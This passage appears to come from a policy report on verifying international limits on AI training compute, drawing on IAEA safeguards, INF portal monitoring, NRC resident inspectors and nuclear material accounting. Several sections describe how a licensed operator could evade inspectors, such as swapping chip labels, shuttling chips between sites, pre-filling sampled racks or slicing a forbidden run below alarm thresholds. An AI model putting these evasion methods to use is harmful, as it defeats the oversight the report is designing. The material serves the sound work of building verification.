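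Someone could swap a camera or feed it old pictures, so the agency keeps its cameras in housings that reveal tampering and uses digital signatures to detect altered images. Every meter and network monitor that inspectors left in a data centre would need the same precautions.

At the end of 2024 the IAEA had its own cameras at 231 facilities in 33 states and shared the use of 411 cameras owned by national or regional authorities. It verified about 25,800 seals that year. Equipment at 167 facilities sent data to the agency remotely, which reduces trips and lets it spot failing instruments sooner. By mid-2025 all the safeguards department's equipment, from cameras to laboratory machines, had cost over €259 million.

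Most of these devices monitor things that seldom move. A cask of spent fuel may stand in the same spot for decades, so a broken seal or a person in the picture is worth investigating. But technicians in a data hall open servers all week, and an inspector reviewing the footage would see hundreds of harmless repairs. Software might help with the review. The IAEA has approved image-recognition software for surveillance footage at seven facilities in Canada and reports that it saves inspectors a substantial amount of time. But that software looks for unusual movement of nuclear equipment. It is probably harder to tell a repair from a theft, since both begin with a technician pulling out a server.

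It may be better to guard the room than to seal each server. At five nuclear sites the agency has installed laser curtains that detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. At an AI facility, inspectors could seal the spares cage, the unused network ports and any crates in transit, leave the servers unsealed, and check everything that leaves the hall. Staff would need somewhere to hand over broken parts and would have to accept searches on the way out.

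### When the record breaks

Inspectors use seals, cameras or their own presence to keep an unbroken record, which they call continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they can no longer assume that the last count still holds, and they have to measure again. Remeasuring spent fuel is slow because it is dangerously radioactive and may be inside a closed cask. At some stores the agency therefore uses two independent systems, so that if one fails, the other should still cover the gap. In the year to June 2025, it approved such an arrangement for a dry storage site in Brazil.

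War has kept inspectors away from some facilities in Ukraine. The agency credits its remote equipment with helping to keep its monitoring continuous there, and shipments of spent fuel from three power stations to a store at Chornobyl, suspended in 2022, have resumed under unattended monitoring. But the agency could not verify some of the material Ukraine had declared, so it again withheld its "broader conclusion", the finding that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The EU (2026) noted this with regret at a board meeting in June. Iran is a worse case. It took down some of the agency's cameras in 2022, and for 2025 the agency could reach no conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

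After a gap in monitoring, a recount is much less useful at an AI facility than at a nuclear one. Inspectors can rule out that uranium was put in a bomb by checking that it is still in its drum and weighs what it should, but a chip that is still in its rack may have been used for a forbidden training run throughout the gap. With 10,000 H100s, an operator could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and a full count the next morning would find every chip in place. Seals and cameras can only establish where the chips were, so an inspectorate would also need a separate record of what they computed.

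The agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems exceeded 99.9 percent availability in the year to June 2025. But the agency calculates that figure from the number of failures per use, so it does not show how long each failure lasted, which would matter most at an AI facility.

### How many chips to check

When continuity fails, or for a routine visit, inspectors have to decide how many chips to examine. Nuclear inspectors face the same question with fuel rods and drums, and they have a standard formula for it. Suppose a site should have N chips, D of them are missing, and inspectors pick n entries from the register at random. Each missing chip then has an n/N chance of being in the sample and a 1 − n/N chance of escaping. The chance that all D escape is approximately (1 − n/N)^D. The inspectorate sets this equal to β, the risk of missing the loss that it is prepared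 to accept, and solves for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

With 10,000 chips and a 5 percent risk of missing the loss, the formula gives these sample sizes.

| Chips missing | Chips to check, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 16 | 1,700 |
| 8 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Large losses are easy to catch because the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing. A site with 100,000 chips would also need only about 300 checks to detect the loss of 1 percent. But detecting the loss of sixteen chips, the largest cluster that the 2025 draft would let anyone keep undeclared, would take about 17,000 checks at a site that big.

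Inspections would take more work than the table suggests, because H100s commonly come eight to a server, so sixteen missing chips could be just two servers out of 1,250. Putting N = 1,250 and D = 2 into the formula gives 970 servers to open, so inspectors might as well open them all. At ten minutes per server, opening all 1,250 would take five inspectors about a week. The operator would also have to shut down each server in turn, which would disrupt its research.

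Inspectors could spread the work over several visits. Checking 424 chips per visit would give them a 50 percent chance each time of noticing that 16 were missing. After four visits, they would have a 94 percent chance of having noticed, for about the same total effort as one large inspection. This works only if the chips stay missing and the inspectors draw a fresh random sample each time. An operator who knew which racks came next could fill the gaps beforehand.

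### What a serial number leaves out

The formula assumes that an inspector who checks a missing chip's place will notice that it is gone, but staff could move the chip's serial number label to a cheaper chip. Inspectors could instead have each machine report its chips' serial numbers electronically. This would cover the whole site in minutes, but the numbers would come from the operator's own software.

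Nuclear inspectors check spent fuel directly rather than relying on labels. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, which they look for with special viewing devices. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a floating robot for this work. Inspectors could similarly check a chip by using equipment they control to run a timed calculation that only the genuine chip model could finish fast enough.

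An operator with two sites could also truck genuine chips from one to the other before each inspection, making both registers look complete. Inspectors can prevent this by counting the chips at both sites on the same day, or by sealing the first site's chips until they have finished at the second.

Sampling from the register also can't reveal chips that were never on it. To find those, inspectors have to choose racks at random and check the chips they find against the register. They should include some rooms that supposedly contain no chips.

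### Whether the nuclear model carries over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. She assessed how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could start.

Krawec's most promising candidate is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts keep the relevant items. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. She gives a middling rating to voluntary reporting, which would extend the documents that AI companies already publish about their models' abilities and risks.

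Krawec gives a low rating to hardware inventories, the nearest thing to a chip register. She considers the idea conceptually sound. Her doubt is that no central body has the power to demand such a list. A treaty to license AI facilities would have to create that body, so her rating is weak evidence about whether chip registers would work at a licensed facility, though it is a good reason not to expect them next year.

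Her inventory would also cover ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. This makes cheating harder, because an operator hiding 1,000 chips would also have to hide the servers around them and their cooling equipment. The public database could help too, since a shipping record for 200 cooling units would be hard to reconcile with a register that showed no new chips.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the nuclear comparison is a mistake from the start. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission is the bomb. They also argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China,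 and the few companies that dominate chip production may not do so forever. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, and anyone can copy a trained model. Horowitz and Kahn would rather govern AI through standards bodies and existing agencies, such as those for aviation and medicines.

This is a strong argument against controlling AI everywhere, but a weaker one against inspecting a licensed facility, where the operator has agreed to the count and the chips are in a known building. AI's wide usefulness doesn't make those chips harder to count. Smuggling still matters, because an accurate register of one building is less useful if a rival has 10,000 unrecorded chips in another. That is a reason to search for undeclared sites as well as inspect licensed ones.

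The ease of copying model weights is a more serious problem, even inside the building. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage describes an agency that would inspect data centres to make sure chips aren't going missing and nobody is sneaking out model weights on thumb drives. The IAEA's methods suit the first task, because an inventory would show that a stolen chip was missing. An inventory wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the weights, because the originals would still be there.

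Horowitz and Kahn also observe that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Nuclear inspectors can base D in the sampling formula on physics, because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. No particular number of chips marks a similar boundary. Scher and colleagues accept that their limit of 16 might have to fall to 8. That change alone would raise the number of checks at a 10,000-chip site from about 1,700 to about 3,100.

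## What resident inspectors do, and where they have failed

Resident inspectors work at a site every day, so they can investigate an alarm while its cause is still present. Suppose the power meters at a licensed facility show 13 megawatts, the full load for 10,000 H100s, on a night when the schedule lists the machines as idle. A resident could be in the data hall within ten minutes, checking the screens and questioning the night shift. A team from abroad might need two days to arrive, and by then a forbidden training run could be over.

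Residents can also walk through the building at unexpected times and watch technicians replace a rack or lay a cable. They get to know the staff, and a technician who would never write to an international agency might mention an odd job to an inspector she has seen every morning for a year. Visiting inspectors have much less time for this. Before the United States put residents at its nuclear power plants, inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

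Some people want similar staff inside today's AI companies. Leicht's *Send Them In* proposes that a few people from an outside organisation always be present at each company, with access to its internal chat, logs and executives. Leicht argues that many of the riskiest decisions, such as how to set up a training run, come long before a model's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent evaluators embedded in the leading laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Both proposals concern companies that are free to develop AI, so their inspectors would look for danger more than for breaches of a licence. Weapons factories and nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for decades, and the inspectors' record is mixed.

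### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988 the first 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but could not enter the plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

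At Votkinsk, permitted work looked very much like forbidden work, as it would at a licensed AI facility. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left in similar canisters on similar railcars. One measurable difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

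To detect those 20 centimetres inside a closed canister, the Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan. They could also choose eight times a year to have a canister opened. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year, eight random openings would have given inspectors a one-in-ten chance of finding a single disguised SS-20, and about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of ten. The openings would therefore have given good protection against a production run, which was what mattered militarily, though not against a single illegal missile.

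CargoScan did not come into regular use until the end of March 1990, almost 22 months after the treaty took effect. Soviet officials had objected to its X-ray safety, the storage of its magnetic tapes and its operating procedures. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched it for more than a week. On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking it away, and two more missiles left the same day without being X-rayed. The American commander had photographs taken and had the first canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both sides then settled the procedures over five days at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

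The inspectors could not stop the railcars, but officials in Washington knew about the refusal immediately and had pictures of it. If inspectors had only visited periodically, the missiles might have been gone for weeks before anyone could object.

At Magna, the Soviet inspectors had a two-mile fence to patrol, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the gates each week. Until their equipment arrived, they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo was big enough to be a missile stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

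INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under the START I treaty, which did not allow X-ray imaging but had them record an identifying mark on each missile. Russia's matching right to monitor a plant in Utah had lapsed that April because the United States had stopped making the missile monitored there, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US defence agency that ran the mission. Russia therefore continued to host American monitors but had none of its own in the United States.

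*Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025) explains that gate inspection depends on a secure perimeter, a known set of exits and sensors that can recognise the forbidden item. An AI facility could meet these conditions for chips, which are solid objects with serial numbers. Weights are harder to stop at a gate, and a forbidden experiment can be run without anything leaving the site. The INF inspectors did not need access to the factory floor because a missile is no use until it leaves the factory, but resident inspectors at an AI facility would have to work inside.

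### Residents at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors inside the plants it regulates. Its predecessor began a trial in June 1974, with two inspectors covering four reactor sites. The NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors the next year. It moved faster after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

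There were about 150 resident inspectors in 2022. On an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the operators' log, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed the problems it has found. They ask employees about safety concerns and take confidential complaints. They are also the first to assess an accident.

NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) sets the current rules. Sites with one or two reactors get two resident inspectors, and sites with three get three. An inspector should be on site every working day, and a gap in coverage should not normally exceed three working days. Each site must also get at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times the operator cannot predict.

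The fifty-hour minimum covers less than 1 percent of the roughly 5,600 hours a year that the NRC defines as nights and weekends. The commission can accept this because a reactor's condition usually changes slowly, so a leak that starts on Saturday can still be found on Monday. But a training run that starts on Friday evening with 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP before Sunday.

### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

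The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had two resident inspectors when it came close to a serious accident. On 7 March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC initially estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

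The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the residents had seen signs of it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes what they knew:

- Unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve. The legal limit was 1 gallon.
- Workers had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that, they had seldom needed to.
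- Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust.
- A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the residents photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000.

The resident did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them important. He did not know what the rust might mean, and assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. His colleague said he would have assumed the same. FirstEnergy had not cleaned the lid, although its work orders and later reports indicated that it had.

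The two men had a hard job. FirstEnergy produced several hundred problem reports a month, and a senior engineering post responsible for Davis-Besse at the NRC's regional office was vacant for long periods. The regional office knew some of the signs but sent no extra inspectors. Specialists at headquarters might have understood what the rust meant, but nobody told them, since the NRC did not routinely pass on information that seemed unimportant. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections.

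Headquarters made matters worse. It had known for years that such tubes could crack, and in spring 2001 a plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several of its own. The NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, then let FirstEnergy run it until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for the company's finances. The commission's chairman sharply criticised that finding, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

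Davis-Besse is the most useful warning for an AI inspectorate because the inspectors were on site and had the evidence, but each sign was below the threshold for action. Someone breaking an AI licence could deliberately keep every sign below that threshold. A run that takes 1,000 H100s twelve days could be split into 576 half-hour slices, fewer than two a night for a year, and each slice might look like a failed job or a maintenance test. Residents would need to log every small oddity, and specialists elsewhere would need to look for patterns in the logs.

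The NRC's rules still discourage inspectors from tracking minor problems. From 2000, inspectors could report only problems of more than minor significance. The 2026 manual says that inspectors and their managers shall not track or trend minor findings, although inspectors may include some in a twice-yearly review. The NRC expects the company to do the tracking. That is defensible at a power plant, because the owner also wants to avoid a meltdown. FirstEnergy lost about $640 million over the shutdown and repairs. But an AI operator that breaks its licence on purpose could not be trusted to keep the list of anomalies.

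### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

The NRC has recently reduced its inspections. In 2025 it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks under each procedure, instead of somewhere between the minimum and the maximum. In March 2026 it dropped five of the residents' thirteen standard procedures and moved their most important requirements into other procedures, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). These steps and planned changes to security inspections cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commission's main justification is that plants perform better than they did in 2000.

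That may well be true of the industry as a whole, but Davis-Besse also had a good record on paper while acid was dissolving its reactor lid. An AI inspectorate would face the same pressure after five years with no detected violations, even though a facility that successfully hid its violations would have the same record.

The commission also raised the limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at any one site from seven years to ten, because posts were hard to fill (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). In voting for the change, Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old rule forced inspectors to move house at least every seven years. According to the NRC, about 10.8 percent of its staff were expected to leave in the 2025 fiscal year, during a hiring freeze with few exceptions.

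### Watching chemical weapons disappear

OPCW inspectors had a simpler job at the plants that destroyed chemical weapons. In Kentucky, where the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, they watched around the clock while the plant was operating (OPCW, 2022). The weapons were stored at a neighbouring depot, which inspectors only visited. On one three-day visit, they accounted for every weapon in storage and checked the paperwork for all those sent to the plant since October 2020, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*.

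Inspectors could check the two sets of records against each other. If the depot had shipped 1,000 rockets and the plant had destroyed 998, someone would have had to find the other two. The inspectors didn't have to judge anyone's intentions, and the total could only go down. The PBS report *U.S. set to destroy its last chemical weapons* puts the American stockpile at more than 30,000 tons by the end of the Cold War, so the job was huge but finite.

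Even so, the terms of inspection had to change. OPCW's *Modifications to the Facility Agreement* (2018) revised the arrangements for an explosive destruction system at the plant in Pueblo, Colorado. An AI facility that bought new kinds of chips every year or two would need such revisions often.

The destruction plants are a good model for the disposal of old chips, which the 2025 draft agreement would also have inspectors supervise. The model suits research poorly because the work may change from month to month and the number of forbidden experiments should always be zero.

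### Who inspects whom

The INF inspectors worked for the rival government, while OPCW inspectors work for an international organisation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) looked at how common each arrangement is, using an Uppsala University database of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties. With many members, mutual inspections are hard to organise, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutions use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other do, but the IAEA still keeps inspectors continuously at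 Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

These figures show what negotiators chose, which is weak evidence about what works. They also don't settle the question for AI, because a treaty might have a hundred members while nearly all the licensed facilities were in two of them. Mixed teams seem best. The inspectorate would employ all the inspectors, but an American and a Chinese inspector would both be on site, along with inspectors from countries with no leading AI companies.

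Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous data monitoring, with on-site inspection as a backstop, triggered partly by anomalies in the data. That makes sense for thousands of ordinary data centres. At a handful of licensed facilities, however, resident inspectors would need to be on site before an anomaly appears, because a large run can finish within a day or two.

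### A working week at a licensed facility

No AI facility has a team of resident inspectors, so this is only a sketch of one for a site with 10,000 H100s. Staffing one post around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. Two such posts and a day staff of 12 would make a team of 22, somewhat smaller than the one at Votkinsk.

| Task | When | Staff |
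|---|---|---|
| Guard the data hall door and loading dock, and check parts against the register | Around the clock | Five technicians |
| Watch the power meters, cameras and network monitors | Around the clock | Five systems operators |
| Compare running jobs with the approved schedule | Daily | Four machine-learning engineers |
| Witness chip replacements and rack changes | About ten chips a week, plus larger jobs | Two hardware engineers |
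| Trace cables and test the network monitors | One zone a day | Two network security engineers |
| Translate records and interviews | Daily | Two interpreters |
| Plan surprise walks, meet the operator and report to headquarters | Daily | A leader and a deputy |

On Monday the leader might draw random times for three walks through the building, at least one at night or on the weekend, and tell nobody until ten minutes before each. On Tuesday the operator replaces a rack of network switches while a network engineer watches and updates the diagram. On Wednesday an approved job runs three hours over its estimate. A machine-learning engineer asks the researcher why, checks the answer against the logs and records it even if it sounds reasonable. On Thursday two inspectors have coffee with the night technicians. On Friday the team sends its list of oddities to headquarters, where specialists compare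 it with lists from other facilities.

The residents would need the right to enter any room with computing equipment, at any hour and without an escort's permission. They would also need to be able to tell a normal training log from a strange one. The Davis-Besse team fell short at the equivalent task at a nuclear plant. At nuclear fuel plants, the NRC makes residents generalists and sends specialists for subjects such as radiation control, according to its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026). An AI inspectorate could likewise send specialists to examine unusual training methods. Deciding whether the research itself fits the licence is harder still, and might need auditors who sit with the research teams.

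### Friendship and boredom

Inspectors who spend years with the same people may start to see things the way those people do, which regulators call capture. The NRC discourages residents from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. In its early years, the NRC thought the best protection was to have at least two residents at each site, so that each might notice if the other became too lenient. But the two residents at Davis-Besse both trusted the company to clean the reactor lid.

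The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the commission's guidance on residents' assignments and objectivity was inconsistent. The 2026 rules for fuel plants require each resident to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. This requirement is modest and sensible, because an inspector who has seen how another operator handles a problem is less likely to accept a bad explanation at their own site.

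At Votkinsk, rotation was much faster. The first two American commanders swapped places every three or four weeks, and under START most monitors served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks at a time. The monitors also came from a rival country, which probably helped keep them skeptical. One of those commanders, Colonel George Connell, said he was "paid to be skeptical". But some warmth is useful. In a statement carried by The Moscow Times (2012), the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency said growing trust between the two countries had helped them dismantle weapons together for years afterwards.

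An AI facility is too complicated for three-week postings, and the field changes much too fast for ten-year ones. Postings of two or three years seem about right, with staggered departures so that at least one inspector always remembers why the facility is set up as it is.

Boredom may be a bigger danger for resident inspectors than friendship with the people they inspect. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the Votkinsk team in 1991, described 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching traffic leave the plant. The 30 Americans lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to request outings a day ahead, were often refused, and always had an escort. The Soviet inspectors in Utah lived more comfortably, in a $1.6 million housing complex with a swimming pool and tennis courts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they did the same monotonous work.

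People who watch for something that almost never happens get worse at noticing it. Airports deal with this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners see. An AI inspectorate could likewise hide an unregistered drive in a crate of broken parts, or run a harmless undeclared job with the knowledge of one senior manager, and record how long the residents took to find it. This would also give the inspectorate an estimate of how often residents miss things, which the NRC did not have for Davis-Besse.

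### Who may reject an inspector

Host governments usually have some say over which inspectors they admit. This is reasonable because an inspector could be a spy, but it also lets a government remove the people who know the site best. In 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a state's power to reject inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject a person on the OPCW's list of inspectors and can object later, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. This rule can't be applied directly to resident inspectors, because they are always on site. An AI treaty could have each state approve a large pool in advance, perhaps five candidates for every post, and limit how many it may reject in a year. A rejected resident should stay until a replacement has taken over. The treaty should also forbid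 states from rejecting everyone from one country, because otherwise the United States and China could each exclude the inspectors the other trusts most.

### What the team would cost

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also estimate that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Its €33 million verification budget for 2026 therefore comes to roughly €330,000 per inspector, though the budget also pays for other work. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

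Of the 22 residents in the sketch above, only the six machine-learning and network security engineers would need pay close to AI industry levels. At $700,000 each for those six and $130,000 for the rest, salaries would come to about $6.3 million a year. That is about 2 percent of the price of the facility's chips, roughly $310 million at 2025 H100 prices. The operator could pay this as a licence fee to the inspectorate, which would choose and pay the staff itself.

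Ten such facilities would need 220 residents, 40 of them machine-learning engineers. The total is more than twice the size of the OPCW's inspectorate. Recruiting the engineers would be harder than raising the money. The NRC already offers residents a special pay scale and incentives to stay and relocate, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and it still struggles to fill posts. Some engineers could come on loan from the national AI institutes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that these institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify AI agreements. That work would be a good start on training the engineers.

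The inspectorate should also avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. The NRC limits only how long an inspector stays at one site, so a good inspector can move to another plant and remain with the commission. For AI, the bigger worry is that inspectors will leave to work for the operators they inspected. A resident who hopes for a $2 million job with the operator next year has a strong reason not to annoy it, so the contract should bar residents from working for any operator they have inspected until at least a few years after they leave.

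## Accounting for compute

Besides locating a facility's chips, inspectors need to find out how much computation the chips have done and whether the declared experiments explain all of it. They could keep accounts of this computation, as the IAEA does for plutonium that moves through a plant as liquid or powder and can't be counted like fuel rods. But at the largest plants, the ordinary measurement error in the nuclear accounts is bigger than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

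### How the nuclear accounts work

Inspectors take the plutonium present at the last stocktaking, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what is there now. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 700 and ships 690. It should have 510 left. If inspectors find 505, then 5 kilograms are unaccounted for.

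The gap between the records and the material found should be zero at a store of sealed fuel assemblies, and any other result means a bookkeeping mistake or a theft. The gap is almost never zero at a plant that handles liquids and powders, because every weighing and sample has a small error and some material sticks to the pipes. The operator combines these errors into a standard deviation, σ, which is the typical size of the gap when nothing is missing. The IAEA expects σ to be about 0.3 percent of the material at a uranium fuel factory. It expects 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, and 25 percent at a waste store.

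Inspectors then have to choose how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If the errors are normally distributed, an alarm set at 1.645σ has a 5 percent false alarm rate. But if someone steals exactly 1.645σ, the alarm will fail to go off half the time, because errors will pull the measured gap below the alarm level. The loss has to be twice as large, or 3.29σ, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If σ is 10 kilograms, the alarm level is about 16 kilograms, and a loss has to reach about 33 kilograms to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

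The agency compares this with its "significant quantity", the 8 kilograms of plutonium it treats as roughly enough for a bomb, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also sets deadlines for detecting a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium oxide one to three weeks, and plutonium still inside spent fuel one to three months. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the standard goals for detecting the loss of a significant quantity as one month for separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may allow itself longer in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

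### The limit at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That could yield as much as 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002), by the campaign group Greenpeace. With an error of 1 percent, σ is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, and 3.29σ is about 260 kilograms. Lyman quotes a 1990 estimate of 246 kilograms by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assumed a slightly lower throughput. With one stocktaking a year, the plant could lose enough plutonium for 30 bombs before the accounts alone gave inspectors a 95 percent chance of noticing.

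More frequent accounts would help, because in one week the plant would process about 150 kilograms, and 3.29 percent of that is 5 kilograms, which is below the significant quantity. But emptying the equipment, measuring everything and settling the discrepancies takes about a week, so a plant that did this weekly would have no time left for production. Inspectors therefore have to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, which adds new errors. Weekly accounts are also weaker against someone who takes 3 kilograms every week. If an instrument always reads slightly high, the error doesn't average out over the year.

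The IAEA spent years preparing for Rokkasho and did not expect the accounts to be enough. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) says that everyone had always recognised that the measurements could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity. The agency therefore added more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 camera systems, inventory checks roughly every ten days, and continuous inspection. It shares a laboratory on the site with the Japanese government, so inspectors can analyse samples there instead of waiting for results from Austria.

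Even with all this preparation, one of the most important instruments gave false readings during testing. It measures dissolved fuel in a special tank, using tubes that bubble air through the liquid to gauge its pressure. Air collected under the sheaths around the tubes and distorted the readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Ehinger and Johnson still considered well-trained inspectors in the plant more valuable than any of the equipment. The system's designers gave most of the credit for its success to full cooperation between the agency, Japan and the operator. An AI inspectorate could not count on that cooperation from a government that wanted to cheat.

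### Gaps at Tokai and THORP

Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, shows how long a gap can last. In January 2003 the government said that the plant should have extracted 206 kilograms more plutonium since 1977 than it had measured. That was about 3 percent of the 6.9 tonnes it had produced. *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reported that in April the government cut the figure to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error. Officials attributed the other 147 kilograms to liquid waste (106), the metal casings of the fuel (12) and radioactive decay (29).

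Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is very hard to measure. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA confirmed the plant had measured its waste badly but said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. The agency may well be right, but enough plutonium for seven bombs was still unaccounted for after the correction, so it had to base its confidence on evidence other than the accounts.

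At a nearby fuel factory, plutonium dust had settled inside 17 glove boxes, sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. By 1994, six years after the factory opened, about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for. The operator's device for measuring the dust in place had an error of about 15 percent, or more than 10 kilograms on a total of 69, so a bomb's worth could have been missing even if the measured dust matched the whole gap. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the glove boxes open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kilograms.

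The third case was an accidental leak at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England. A pipe leaked for about nine months before the operator found it in April 2005. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped inside the plant, and Lyman puts the plutonium in it at 190 kilograms. The accountants did notice an odd difference in March, before any safety alarm had revealed the leak. But by then it had been leaking for eight months, at a plant whose operator had told an IAEA conference in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. Nobody was trying to hide this loss, and a theft would have been harder to detect because a thief would have taken less and falsified the records.

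### The same sum for chips

The basic account for compute is simple:

unaccounted compute = capacity − verified idle time − verified workloads

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and the length of the period. Verified idle time is the capacity of chips that inspectors are satisfied ran nothing. Verified workloads are the declared jobs that inspectors have checked, for instance by rerunning parts of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the goal as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

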